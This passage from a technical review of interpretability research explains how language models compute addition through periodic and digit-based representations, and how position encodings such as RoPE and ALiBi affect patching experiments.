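| 12 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1.49 |
| 13 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| **14** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** | **4** |
| 15 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.81 |

Among the numbers from 10 to 19, only 14 gets the full score. But 4 and 24 tie with it because all three short periods divide 10, so the model also needs a record of the answer's rough size. A circle with period 100 breaks this tie, while the short periods separate 14 from its neighbours. On its own, the period-100 circle would give 13 a score of 0.998 and 14 a score of 1, so a little noise could change the answer.

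Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found Fourier features in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), which they had fine-tuned to 99.7% accuracy on sums of numbers up to 260. These features are parts of a hidden state that follow sine and cosine waves as the number changes. The team converted the output of each attention layer and MLP into scores for every possible answer. Some outputs favoured all numbers near the correct one, while others favoured all numbers with the right remainder after division by a number such as 2. For "Put together 15 and 93", the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers. Adding together the five strongest waves in the final scores was enough to identify the correct answer, 108.

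To test whether the model uses these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of its components' outputs. Removing the short waves from the MLPs or the long waves from attention did not hurt performance. They concluded that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and that attention mainly determines its remainders. The same network trained on addition from scratch, without pre-training, developed only the long waves and was less accurate, but it reached perfect test accuracy when it started with pre-trained token vectors.

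Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the circles with a straight line that records size, and called the resulting shape a helix. They modelled the hidden state at a number a as

h(a) = C · B(a), where B(a) lists a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The matrix C, which they fitted to the model's hidden states, converts these nine values into a full hidden state. They then ran the model on a′+b, replaced the hidden state at a′ with the fitted state for a, and measured how far the logit of a+b rose. In GPT-J, the largest rise across layers was:

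| State inserted at the first operand | Rise in the logit of a+b |
|---|---|
| Actual hidden state from the source run | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine directions in which the states vary most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would work with the numbers in any order. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the nine directions of greatest variation outperformed the helix. Hidden states therefore probably contain numerical information that the helix misses.

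According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the operands' helices to the last position. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into token scores. This method of adding by angle is called the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small transformers trained on modular addition. In some layers, replacing the last position's hidden state with a nine-parameter helix for a+b preserved the answer better than using the 27 directions of greatest variation.

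The study doesn't show how the MLPs add the angles. The usual formula is

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

where x and y are the two operands' angles. It requires the model to multiply a quantity that depends on one operand by a quantity that depends on the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model does this but could not isolate the step. The evidence was also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for the sum accounted for less of the last position's effect. They think that this model probably uses a modified method.

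The two studies also differ on the role of attention. Zhou and colleagues attribute the calculation of remainders in GPT-2 XL to it, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs do most of the adding in GPT-J. A few late attention heads in GPT-J output the sum, but they take it from earlier MLPs. If GPT-2 XL has similar heads, its attention outputs could show the right remainders even if attention did not calculate them.

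### Separate neurons for each digit

In 2024, Levy and Geva found that probes could read a number's digits, but not its full value, from a model's hidden states, even in models that represent "347" as one token. (Kadlčík and colleagues later recovered full values with a probe based on waves.) Baeumel and colleagues then investigated whether models also calculate digit by digit.

Each neuron received a Fisher score for each digit position. The score is high when a neuron responds similarly to sums that have the same digits to add in that position and differently to other sums. For example, 157+431, 237+361 and 767+211 all have 7+1 in the units position. Neurons that scored above a threshold formed the group for that position. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the groups, which were largely distinct from one another.

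In the earlier example from *Modular Arithmetic*, replacing the units neurons changed 578 to 573. Baeumel and colleagues also measured the probability of each of the eight ways to combine the digits of the original and source answers. Replacing the hundreds neurons in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the predicted combination from 0.23% to 45.79%, and no other combination gained more than about 5 percentage points. Replacing the units neurons had a less specific effect, raising the probability of the predicted combination by 31 points but also raising that of the number with both the units and tens digits of the source answer by 11.

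The replacement's success also varied between models. On addition problems, it produced exactly the predicted number in 44–54% of cases in OLMo 2 7B, but in only 15–33.5% in Llama 3 70B. On subtraction problems, the rates for Llama 3 70B were 7.5–20.5%. Either the groups are incomplete, or other components can override them.

For 6+8, the units neurons would produce the 4. The tens neurons would have to produce a 1 although neither operand has a tens digit, so they would need information about the units. Such carries are the main difficulty for an account based on independent digits. The main experiments excluded them, so the success rates above are all from sums without carries. Baeumel and colleagues argue from a supplementary experiment on Llama 3 8B that sums with carries use the same mechanisms.

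### Where the accounts overlap

A neuron that is active when the result ends in 4 fits all three accounts. Nikankin and colleagues would label it as a digit pattern, and Baeumel and colleagues would put it in the units group. It can also be part of a periodic code, because any function of a number's last digit can be written exactly as a constant plus waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. Zhou and colleagues found their strongest short waves at periods of about 10, 5, 2½ and 2. For symbolic addition in Llama 3 8B, Naganna and colleagues gave the neurons shared between formats 808 labels for digit patterns in the result, 596 for remainders and 387 for ranges. Short waves encode patterns and remainders, and a range can come from a long wave.

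Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this connection at the level of neurons. They approximated the input to each of GPT-J's 4,587 most influential neurons as a combination of waves in a, b and a+b. When they replaced the real inputs with these approximations and set all other neurons to their average values, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. A neuron's narrow rule may therefore result from the waves in its input, although some neurons may respond to something else, since about a quarter of the performance was lost.

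The accounts differ more clearly in the errors they predict. For 6+8, one would expect:

| Account | Likely wrong answers | Where errors should be most common |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rules | Numbers that satisfy many of the same rules, such as 12 | Sums on which the matching neurons respond weakly |
| Circles | 4 and 24, which share the short periods | Any sum for which the record of size is imprecise |
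| Separate digits | 4, if the carry is lost | Sums with a carry |

GPT-J's mistakes support the account based on circles. The model gets 19.5% of sums wrong when both operands are below 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that, among the wrong answers that are numbers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. If lost carries were responsible, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the units add up to ten or more, but they found no significant difference. The final scores for the possible answers rose and fell with a period of 10, as in the table for 6+8, and on average declined towards larger numbers. This explains both why the errors are off by 10 and why they are more often too low.

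The same test is harder in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets 98% of these sums right and so makes only about 200 errors. GPT-J's errors also can't refute the digit account for the Llama, OLMo and Gemma models that Baeumel and colleagues tested. A more direct test would remove one period from a model and check which wrong answers become more likely.

### One adder for numbers, months and hours

In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues published a study of Llama 3.1 8B that is relevant to all three accounts. They asked how the model answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The months form a circle in the model's hidden states, so it could move six steps around that circle from August to February. It could also turn August into 8, compute 6+8=14, and convert 14 back into a month, February.

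The model's mistakes already suggested the second method. It answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, as in "three months after June", but its accuracy fell to 55% when the answer passed December. A model that added by moving around a circle should not show this drop, because the step from December to January is the same as any other.

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find, for each task, subspaces that hold the two inputs and the answer at the last position. The table gives the share of substitutions that produced the predicted answer, before and after the MLP of layer 18:

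| Task | Starting value (before the MLP) | Number added (before the MLP) | Answer (after the MLP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The inputs to the calendar and clock questions are still separate just before this MLP, and the answer is present after it, so an important step of the calculation happens in this single MLP. The evidence for ordinary sums is weaker, because swapping an operand worked in fewer than two-thirds of cases. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two operands may be more fused at that point. Sixteen dimensions, the most they tried, may also be too few to isolate one of 100 possible operands.

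They then exchanged answers between tasks. When they patched the answer from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model produced 14, and never a month. The questions "two months after January" and "three months after December" both have the answer March, but patching revealed different sums, 3 and 15. This is strong evidence that the model does not add by moving around a circle of twelve months, where 3 and 15 would be the same point.

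Patching from months to addition gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, if answers exactly 100 too high are counted as correct. In the opposite direction, patching 6+8 into a question about months should produce February. Such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in each of the three calendar and clock tasks. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly without intervention.

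The patches also help explain the model's wrong answers. On month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching into an addition prompt revealed the right sum (here 30) in 63% of interventions. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

To find out how the MLP adds, Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons whose output lies mostly within the answer subspace. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in the layer. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 94.6% to 24.1%, while setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero reduced it only to 86.4%. The 28 neurons are essential to the adder but not all of it, since the rest of the network was still running.

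The neurons fell into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group's response to the sum repeated with that group's period, and the group wrote its output along the directions that encode the same period. Feucht and colleagues had not selected the neurons by period, so this grouping is evidence for a periodic code. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the neurons in each group added up to a vector pointing roughly at the angle that represents 22, so no single neuron needed to represent the whole answer.

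Two of the 28 neurons fit both the circle account and the account based on narrow rules. One is active when two even numbers are added, and the other when an even and an odd number are added. Each looks like a simple rule, and together they form the period-2 part of the code. When Feucht and colleagues removed just these two, probability moved to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. The circle account predicts this error, whereas there would be no reason to expect it from a units circuit that stored each digit separately.

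The same neurons may help explain the missing multiplication. Llama's MLPs calculate a neuron's activation by multiplying two readings of the hidden state. For calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one reading that depended mainly on the starting value and another that depended mainly on the number added. Multiplying them combines the two inputs, as the formula for adding angles requires. For ordinary sums, however, both readings depended on both operands in all 28 neurons, so it is still not fully clear how the model combines the angles of 6 and 8 in "6+8=".

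The steering experiment is less convincing than the ablations. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums to find the position of the sum on each circle. They then moved the hidden states for questions about months, weekdays and hours to the angles of a different sum. For instance, changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average, but only after they increased the size of the circles tenfold. Even then, it worked well for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January".

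An activation ten times its normal size can control the answer without being its usual cause. Other parts of the hidden state presumably still support the original sum, so the intervention has to outweigh them. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company that employs several of the researchers, acknowledges the problem and calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

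The answers that are 100 too high also lack a confirmed explanation. Feucht and colleagues conjecture that the model does not represent the hundreds digit for months, since the sums are always small. The arithmetic is consistent with this, because all six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angles. In ordinary sums, something outside these circles has to distinguish the two numbers. The extra hundred might instead come from the target prompt, whose sum could be as high as 200. Comparing target prompts with sums below and above 100 would help decide between the two explanations.

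The evidence from weekdays is the weakest. Patching worked best when the researchers counted Monday as 5, and steering worked best with Saturday as 0. They chose these numberings after seeing the results and call the situation "messy". The ablations do not depend on the numbering, and removing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on weekday additions of up to seven days from 92% to 41%.

Feucht and colleagues did not test whether separate circuits produce the units and tens, but their result is compatible with a weaker version of the digit account. The neuron groups with periods 2, 5 and 10 determine the last digit, and those with longer periods help determine the tens. Replacing all the short-period neurons together should therefore mainly change the units, much as in Baeumel and colleagues' experiments.

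### A number in text and in an image

Circles may be a less complete description of newer models. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) examines how Gemma 4 12B, which accepts text and images and writes numbers one digit at a time, represents the same answer when it reads a sum or a subtraction as text or as a picture. For each of these four conditions, the researchers learned a 22-dimensional subspace in layer 43 of 48. Swapping the subspace's contents changed the full answer as intended in 69–86% of cases.

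The 11 directions in this subspace that best matched circles accounted for only 23% of its effect, compared with 84% in the same test on Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the difference may come from tokenisation, because Gemma has to output the "1" of "14" first. By layer 43, its hidden state may have changed from a form suited to adding into one suited to outputting digits, so the low figure does not show that Gemma adds without circles.

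Within text or within images, a subspace learned for addition was 77% as effective for subtraction as one learned for subtraction itself, and vice versa. Moving a subspace between text and images for the same operation kept only 53% of the effect. Applying a single rotation and rescaling to the changes between numbers raised this to 91%. The model therefore arranges numbers in a similar way for both kinds of input, but along different directions. A researcher who used the text directions unchanged in an image task might wrongly conclude that the two had little in common.

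Juan and colleagues also separated the digit the model was about to write from the rest of the number. Nine of the 22 dimensions mainly affected the next digit. The other 13 could not affect the digit scores directly, but still carried information about the whole number. In one experiment, they combined the nine dimensions from a run with the answer 52 with the other 13 from a run with the answer 57. The model wrote the 5 as before. In 69% of such pairs, it then completed the number from the second run.

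When the two answers differed in both digits, the model combined the first digit of one with the second digit of the other in 52% of cases. For example, it gave 57 when the answers were 52 and 67. Baeumel and colleagues produced similar mixed answers in Llama, but here the model writes the two digits at separate steps. It already holds information about the second digit while it writes the first, and later layers retrieve that information through attention at the next step. A second model, Ministral 3 14B, showed the same delayed effect.

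## Position encodings and what they do to an intervention

A transformer needs information about token order to distinguish 8−6 from 6−8. The attention score q(i)·k(j)/√d compares the contents of two hidden states but does not itself indicate which token came first, so models use a position encoding. The choice of encoding determines whether a copied activation still contains information about its original position. This matters when a researcher moves an activation to a different position, deletes a token or compares prompts of different lengths. It makes little difference in most of the arithmetic studies so far, which copy activations between the same positions in prompts of equal length.

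### Where each scheme puts position

Models with learned absolute positions, such as GPT-2, have a table with one trained vector per position. Before the first layer, the model adds the vector for position i to the token's own vector:

h₀(i) = e(token) + p(i)

Once a position vector is added to the token embedding, position is part of the hidden state, and later layers can copy, transform or discard it. The original 2017 transformer added fixed sine and cosine patterns at this point.

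Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates the queries and keys in every attention head of every layer by angles proportional to their positions, and adds nothing to the hidden state. It doesn't rotate values, so position affects which tokens a head attends to but not what it copies from them. RoPE is now the default, as Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues note in *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026). GPT-J, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma all use it.

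ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts a penalty from the attention score that grows with distance:

score(i,j) = q(i)·k(j)/√d − m·(i − j)

The slope m is fixed and differs between heads. At long distances the penalty becomes so large that the computer rounds the attention weight to exactly zero. Schröder and colleagues calculate that the steepest head of the 560-million-parameter BLOOM model reaches this point at 124 tokens, if the query and key contribute nothing to the score. Changing an operand further away than that can't affect the answer through this head. Short sums stay well below this limit. Google's T5 models also add a distance-dependent term to the score, but they learn its size during training.

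A model with no position encoding still receives some information about order, because the causal mask hides later tokens. Suppose a head attends equally to every unmasked token, and the start marker has a value of 1 while all other tokens have 0. The head's output is then 1 at the first position, 1/2 at the second and 1/3 at the third, and later layers can use this number to determine position.

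Rounding limits how far this works. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier theory about causal models with no position encoding and limited numerical precision. Such models can recognise whether a text of any length starts with the letter "a", but not whether it ends with one.

The table shows what happens to a key from the first layer when a researcher copies it to another position.

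| Encoding | Where position enters | Copied first-layer key |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | Hidden state, once, before layer 1 | Keeps its old position |
| RoPE | Queries and keys, in every layer | Keeps its old position only if copied after rotation |
| ALiBi, T5 biases | Attention scores | Gets the new distance |
| None | Causal mask only | Has no position to keep |

### Why a rotary score depends on distance

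RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats every pair as a point in a plane. It rotates the point by an angle φ with the matrix

R(φ) = [cos φ, −sin φ; sin φ, cos φ]

Two rotations in a row add their angles, so R(α)R(β) = R(α+β). Transposing the matrix reverses the rotation, so R(α)ᵀ = R(−α). If a pair turns by θ per token, the score between a query q at position i and a key k at position j is

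(R(jθ)k)ᵀ (R(iθ)q) = kᵀ R(−jθ) R(iθ) q = kᵀ R((i−j)θ) q

The score depends on the positions i and j only through their difference, so moving both tokens 100 places leaves it unchanged. If q and k point in directions α and β, the score equals |q|·|k|·cos(α − β + (i−j)θ). The contents of the two tokens determine α − β, and the distance between them adds (i−j)θ.

A head has many such pairs, which turn at different speeds, and its score is the sum of their contributions. In the original scheme, pair r of a head with d entries turns by 10,000^(−2(r−1)/d) radians per token. With 128 entries, the fastest pair completes a full turn in just over six tokens, while the slowest takes about 54,000.

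### Copying a key before or after rotation

Suppose one pair has θ = 1 radian per token, the query and key are both (1, 0), and the query is at position 10. A researcher copies the key from position 7 to position 9.

| Moment of copying | Stored key | Key used at position 9 | Score with the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rotation | (1, 0) | (−0.91, 0.41), after a turn of 9 radians | cos 1 = 0.54 |
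| After rotation | (0.75, 0.66) | (0.75, 0.66), with no further turn | cos 3 = −0.99 |

If a researcher copies the key before rotation, the model rotates it for its new position, one token from the query. If she copies it after rotation, the key keeps its original rotation of 7 radians and scores as if it were still three tokens from the query. If the only other key has a score of 0 and we ignore the division by √d, the copied key gets 63% of the attention when copied before rotation and 27% when copied after.

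A "key patch" can therefore mean two different experiments. Copying the key from position 7 to position 9 before rotation tests what would happen if the content of position 7 were at position 9. Copying it after rotation also carries over its original position, so the head computes the attention score as if the token were still at position 7. The two versions give the same result when the key stays at the same position and only the run changes. The difference also depends on which pairs of dimensions the head relies on, because moving a key by two tokens rotates the slowest pair by only about 0.0002 radians. The same choice arises for the key swap in Llama 3.1 described in the next section.

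TransformerLens, a code library for such experiments, lets researchers read or overwrite a model's values at named points called hooks. The code listed in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026) has separate hooks for the key before rotation (hook_k) and after it (hook_rot_k), with a matching pair for queries.

The two hooks also differ when a model generates an answer over several steps. The library stores the keys of earlier tokens for reuse after hook_k but before rotation. A change at hook_k therefore persists when the model generates the next digit, while a change at hook_rot_k affects only the current step unless the researcher repeats it.

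With ALiBi or T5 biases, the library adds the distance term before the attention-score hook. Copying a score at that hook therefore copies the old distance term along with the query-key match, while copying only the key lets the model add the distance term for the key's new position.

### Moving a whole hidden state

In "6+8=", with the start marker at position 0, the 6 is at position 1 and the 8 is at position 3. If a researcher moves the state of the 6 to position 3 before the first layer, a model with learned absolute positions receives e(6) + p(1) there, instead of the e(6) + p(3) that a 6 typed at position 3 would give. The researcher can correct this exactly by subtracting p(1) and adding p(3), but only before the first layer, because attention and MLPs have transformed the position vector by the time it reaches deeper layers.

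In a rotary model, the moved state is just e(6), so the result is the same as typing a 6 at position 3. Deeper states can also carry information about their original context. For example, a head that attends to the preceding token writes information about that neighbour into the state, and moving the state moves that information with it. Heads can also write in information about the distance to a landmark such as the start marker.

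Rotary position encodings complicate the experiments in which Mehrafarin and colleagues moved states from a written chain of thought to the end of a shorter prompt. A state copied after layer 13 contains whatever position information the first 13 layers gave it, but the later layers rotate its queries and keys for the new position. This mismatch could make a transfer fail even if the state contained the solution. A researcher could check by adding filler to the shorter prompt until the old and new positions match, though the filler might also affect the result.

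### The same patch in two kinds of vision transformer

The clearest direct comparison of the two encodings concerns images rather than numbers. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (October 2026) patched two image classifiers, one with learned absolute positions and one with RoPE. Both classifiers cut an image into 14 rows of 14 tiles and process each tile as a token, with no causal mask.

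They measured whether tiles that are close together in the image have similar hidden states, using a rank correlation that reaches 1 if closer tiles are always more similar. In the source run, the model saw the image as usual. In the target run, they shuffled the tiles' contents before the first layer but kept each grid position's signal in place, which lowered the correlation. They then copied one attention or MLP output at a time from the source run into the target run and measured how much of the drop each copy reversed.

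In the absolute model, copying the first MLP's output restored 80–83% of the loss, measured at the end of the network. In the rotary model, copying the attention output of block 5 (counting from 0) restored 45%, measured directly after that block. The percentages aren't comparable because they were measured at different points, but the locations are consistent with how each model encodes position. An absolute model has position in its input, so an early MLP can already process it, while a rotary model has to build it up through attention.

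A copied output could also raise the correlation by bringing back the content of the image. Mannes and colleagues tested this by changing where the copied activations came from:

| Source of the copied activations | Correlation, absolute model | Correlation, rotary model |
|---|---|---|
| Same image | 0.715 | 0.486 |
| Another image, same positions | 0.732 | 0.484 |
| Same image, positions shuffled | 0.260 | 0.196 |

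The result depended on how the positions were arranged, not on which image was used. Image content could still explain this, because neighbouring tiles look alike in almost any photograph. The average activation over many images is a better control, and it still gave a correlation of 0.56 in the absolute model. Using activations from another image also lowered that model's classification accuracy from 48.3% to 0.6%, so the first MLP's output contains information about a tile's content as well as its position. Copying a number's activation from an early layer of GPT-2 might likewise copy information about its position.

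Removing position also affects rotary and absolute models differently. In four rotary models, the researchers switched off all rotations in the first six blocks only. By the last block, 50–71% of the lost structure had returned, because every later block applies the rotations again. In four absolute models, they instead removed position after the second block by deleting about 20 features that respond to particular rows or columns, and the structure did not recover. A rotary model can therefore compensate for an early ablation of position without backup heads.

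Most of these models also differed in training, but one model used both encodings. Without its rotations, it kept its spatial structure through block 6 and then lost most of it. When it kept the rotations but lost its position vectors, it had no spatial structure until block 3 and then built it up to nearly the normal level. The contrast therefore appears even within one set of weights.

Since rotations encode only offsets, a rotary model needs a fixed reference point to work out absolute positions. Probes at block 4 identified the row and column with 95–100% accuracy for tiles at the edge of the image, but only 14–56% for tiles in the interior. These figures don't apply directly to a language model, where the start marker could serve as the reference point and the causal mask would leave some information about order even with every rotation switched off.

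### Masking, deleting and lining up tokens

To find out whether a model uses the 8 in "6+8+3=", a researcher can block attention to it or delete "+8" from the prompt. Blocking leaves the 6 five tokens before the "=", while deletion leaves it only three tokens before. For the pair in the earlier example, this reduces the score between "=" and 6 from cos 5 = 0.28 to cos 3 = −0.99, although neither token has changed. In an ALiBi head with a slope of 0.5, the penalty shrinks from 2.5 to 1.5. With learned absolute positions, the 3 and the "=" get different position vectors than before. If the answer changes after a deletion, the changed positions may be part of the reason, along with the missing operand.

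Masks can also change the distances between tokens by accident. When a user supplies a mask that marks the padding in a batch of prompts, TransformerLens calculates the rotary positions from that mask. A researcher who uses the padding mask to hide a real token may shift the positions of the tokens after it. Blocking the attention score directly avoids this.

Prompts of unequal length cause a similar problem in models that split numbers into digits. Copying states from "16+8=" into "6+8=" position by position puts the state of "+" where the 8 should be. Matching the tokens by role fixes this, but every state from the 8 onwards then comes from one position later in the source run. Padding the shorter number to "06" keeps the positions equal but makes the prompt less natural.

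In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues addressed the problem of averaging results over prompts of different lengths. Their method uses a schema to divide each prompt into spans that play the same role across prompts. In sentences such as "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject is one span, whether it is "war" or the longer "Black Plague". The method scores connections between individual tokens, adds up the scores within each pair of spans, and averages the totals over prompts. To test the resulting circuit, it maps the spans back to each prompt's tokens. Language models can write the schemas, and the circuits found this way were about as faithful as those based on human-written schemas.

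Ignoring positions distorts the results even for a single prompt. A connection that helps at one position and hurts at another can have a total effect near zero, while one with small effects at every position can look important. In GPT-2 small, on a task about names, the top 1% of connections ranked with such cancellation differed by 17.1% from the top 1% ranked without it, compared with 3.9% between different samples of prompts ranked the same way.

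The method also treats a head's query, key and value as separate connections, so it can distinguish a token that attracts attention from one that supplies content. Its formula for replacing a key doesn't include rotation, so anyone applying it to a rotary model has to decide whether to copy the key from before or after rotation. Schemas don't specify this.

### When a number says how far to look back

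Position can also be part of the problem itself. In "a z b y c x d w 5", for example, the final 5 means "go back five tokens", which leads to "y". Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a small rotary model on such sequences for *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*. The model had 12 layers with one head each. In the harder examples, a jump led to another number, which required another jump, up to four in total. A second model learned to match letters instead. In "a4 b3 c2 d1 fc", the final "c" leads to the pair that starts with "c", so the answer is "c2".

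One rotary pair is enough for a single jump. Give every token the same key v, a vector of length one, and let the query for the number n be v turned backwards by nθ. The earlier derivation then gives

score(i,j) = vᵀ R((i−j)θ) R(−nθ) v = cos((i − j − n)θ)

which is highest when the distance i − j equals n. With θ = 1, the "y" in the example scores 1, its neighbours "b" and "c" score 0.54, and "x" scores −0.42. In the second layer of the trained model, the queries and keys were arranged in much the same way in the plane that contributed most to attention. This is a resemblance between the trained model and the construction, since the researchers did not change the queries to see whether the model would jump to a different place.

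The trouble with longer inputs is that a cosine nearly repeats. A token six places from the right one scores 0.96, and one 44 places away scores 0.9998. A slower rotation puts off the repetition but makes neighbours hard to tell apart. At 0.01 radians per token, a neighbour scores 0.99995. For an input of n tokens, Urrutia and colleagues prove that the lead of the right token over its strongest rival in this construction is at most

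min(1 − cos θ, 2π²/n²)

To match letters, a head can give each letter its own angle and use a rotation so slow that distance hardly matters. With eight letters, the angles are ω = 2π/8 apart, and the lead is at most 1 − cos(ω − nθ). The researchers plotted both limits using speeds typical of their trained models, 0.8 radians per token for looking back and 0.0027 for matching letters. For two lengths, the limits are:

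| Input length | Largest possible lead, looking back | Largest possible lead, matching letters |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tokens | 0.068 | 0.26 |
| 100 tokens | 0.002 | 0.13 |

The trained models differed in the same direction. The researchers trained them on 17-token sequences, then tested them with irrelevant tokens added at the start. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, while the number model barely worked on longer inputs. But the formula doesn't predict the exact limits. With these speeds, the possible lead for letters falls to zero at about 290 tokens, where the trained letter model still did well, probably because it combined several rotary pairs.

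Larger models showed a similar gap when they had to answer without reasoning first:

| Model | Looking back, 32 tokens | Matching letters, 32 tokens | Looking back, 100 tokens | Matching letters, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 99% | 8% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 96% | 7% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | 88% | 6% | 86% |

This is weaker evidence about RoPE, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published these models' position encodings. The selection of models also favoured letters, because the researchers included only models that scored at least 85% on the letter task at 16 tokens and set no such requirement for the number task.

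The researchers classified the heads in their own models by swapping pairs of keys before rotation. After the swap, the attention weights stay at the same positions in a positional head and follow the keys in a symbolic head. The test would not work after rotation, because a rotated key already contains its position and the weights would follow it in every head.

The number model needed positional heads for the jumps and symbolic heads to pass the result on, while the letter model used only symbolic heads. Both models were most accurate once their heads had become clearly positional or symbolic. A purely symbolic head can't attend to a token a given number of positions back. If "y" and "c" change places in the example, the right answer changes from "y" to "c", but a symbolic head would still pick "y".

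### What rotary models can learn and express

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (January 2026) also found a difference between encodings, though they didn't look inside the models. They trained transformers with about 10 million parameters to add four numbers between 0 and 999, with each digit as a separate token. With absolute positions, the models learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units digit last, even when they had to write the units digit first.

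The researchers attribute this order to the statistics of the training data. One operand's hundreds digit helps predict the sum's thousands digit, but one operand's units digit doesn't help predict the sum's units digit, because the other three operands make every outcome equally likely. Lower digits become easier to learn once the model has some information about the carry into the next column. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit, models that wrote the sum starting from the units digit learned none of the lower digits.

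With RoPE or T5-style biases, the models again learned the thousands, hundreds and tens in that order, but had not learned the units digit after more than two million training steps. Zhao and colleagues don't explain this failure, and they tested these encodings only with answers written units-first. Mistral-7B uses RoPE, reads numbers digit by digit and usually adds two four-digit numbers correctly, so the failure can't be a general limit of RoPE. An intervention could help explain it, for instance by checking whether the units digits of all four operands reach the "=" position.

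Jerad and colleagues studied theoretically which patterns a transformer with fixed parameters and limited numerical precision can recognise in texts of any length. The answer depends on whether the rotations ever repeat exactly. If a pair turns by a quarter of a circle per token, positions 1, 5 and 9 have the same angle, and the model can use the remainder of a position after division by 4. At 1 radian per token, no two positions share an angle, because a full circle is 2π radians and π is irrational. Such a model can still look back a fixed number of tokens, using the same cosine as above, but only up to a length at which rounding hides the difference between the cosine for the right token and the closest value for any other token.

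They also trained small models on texts of up to 40 symbols and tested them on texts of up to 500. The best models with specially chosen repeating rotations recognised texts of even length perfectly at all tested lengths. No model with conventional rotations did so at any of seven settings of the base that determines the rotation speeds.

Conventional RoPE usually helped models recognise whether a text ended in "a", which requires looking back one token, but it hurt when the relevant letter was at the start. On that second task, models without position encodings stayed perfect up to an average length of 470.5, compared with 146.9 to 402.9 for rotary models. The lowest figure was at the original base of 10,000.

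Even repeating rotations only help a model keep track of positions, not items. Jerad and colleagues prove that these rotations don't let a transformer decide, for texts of any length, whether the number of 1s is even. Counting therefore needs more than a position encoding, although the choice of encoding affects how accurately trained models count.

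## Rules inferred from numbers in the prompt

To continue "3, 7, 11, 15,", a model has to work out the step of 4 for itself.

Some steps are so common that models store them in their weights. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that turn an item of an ordered series into the next one, such as Monday into Tuesday. They tested heads on numbers, days, months and letters, and called a head a successor head if it favoured the right next item for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia 1.4B, the strongest one relied on features for the last digit, and the feature for 2 was active on "2", "32" and "February". A successor head always moves one step forward, so it helps little when the step is 4 or keeps changing. In those cases, the model has to infer the rule from the prompt.

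### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism for continuing a pattern from the prompt is the induction head, which helps the model predict C after "A B C A B". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the model needs two kinds of head for this. An early head attends from each token to the one before it, so the hidden state at C also records that C follows a B. In a later layer, an induction head at the second B attends to C because its query matches the information about the preceding B in C's key. The value at C supplies the token to copy, and the head raises the score of C as the next token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found the same two-step structure in the weights of a small transformer trained from scratch.

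Removing a single induction head does not always do much harm. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) zero-ablated the strongest induction head in each of several small models and measured how well the models still copied from the prompt. This hurt copying more than ablating random heads did in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did about as much harm or more.

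An induction head that matches tokens can't continue a sequence in which no number repeats. But a model could apply the same mechanism to values it calculates from the numbers, such as the differences between them.

### A sequence whose differences repeat

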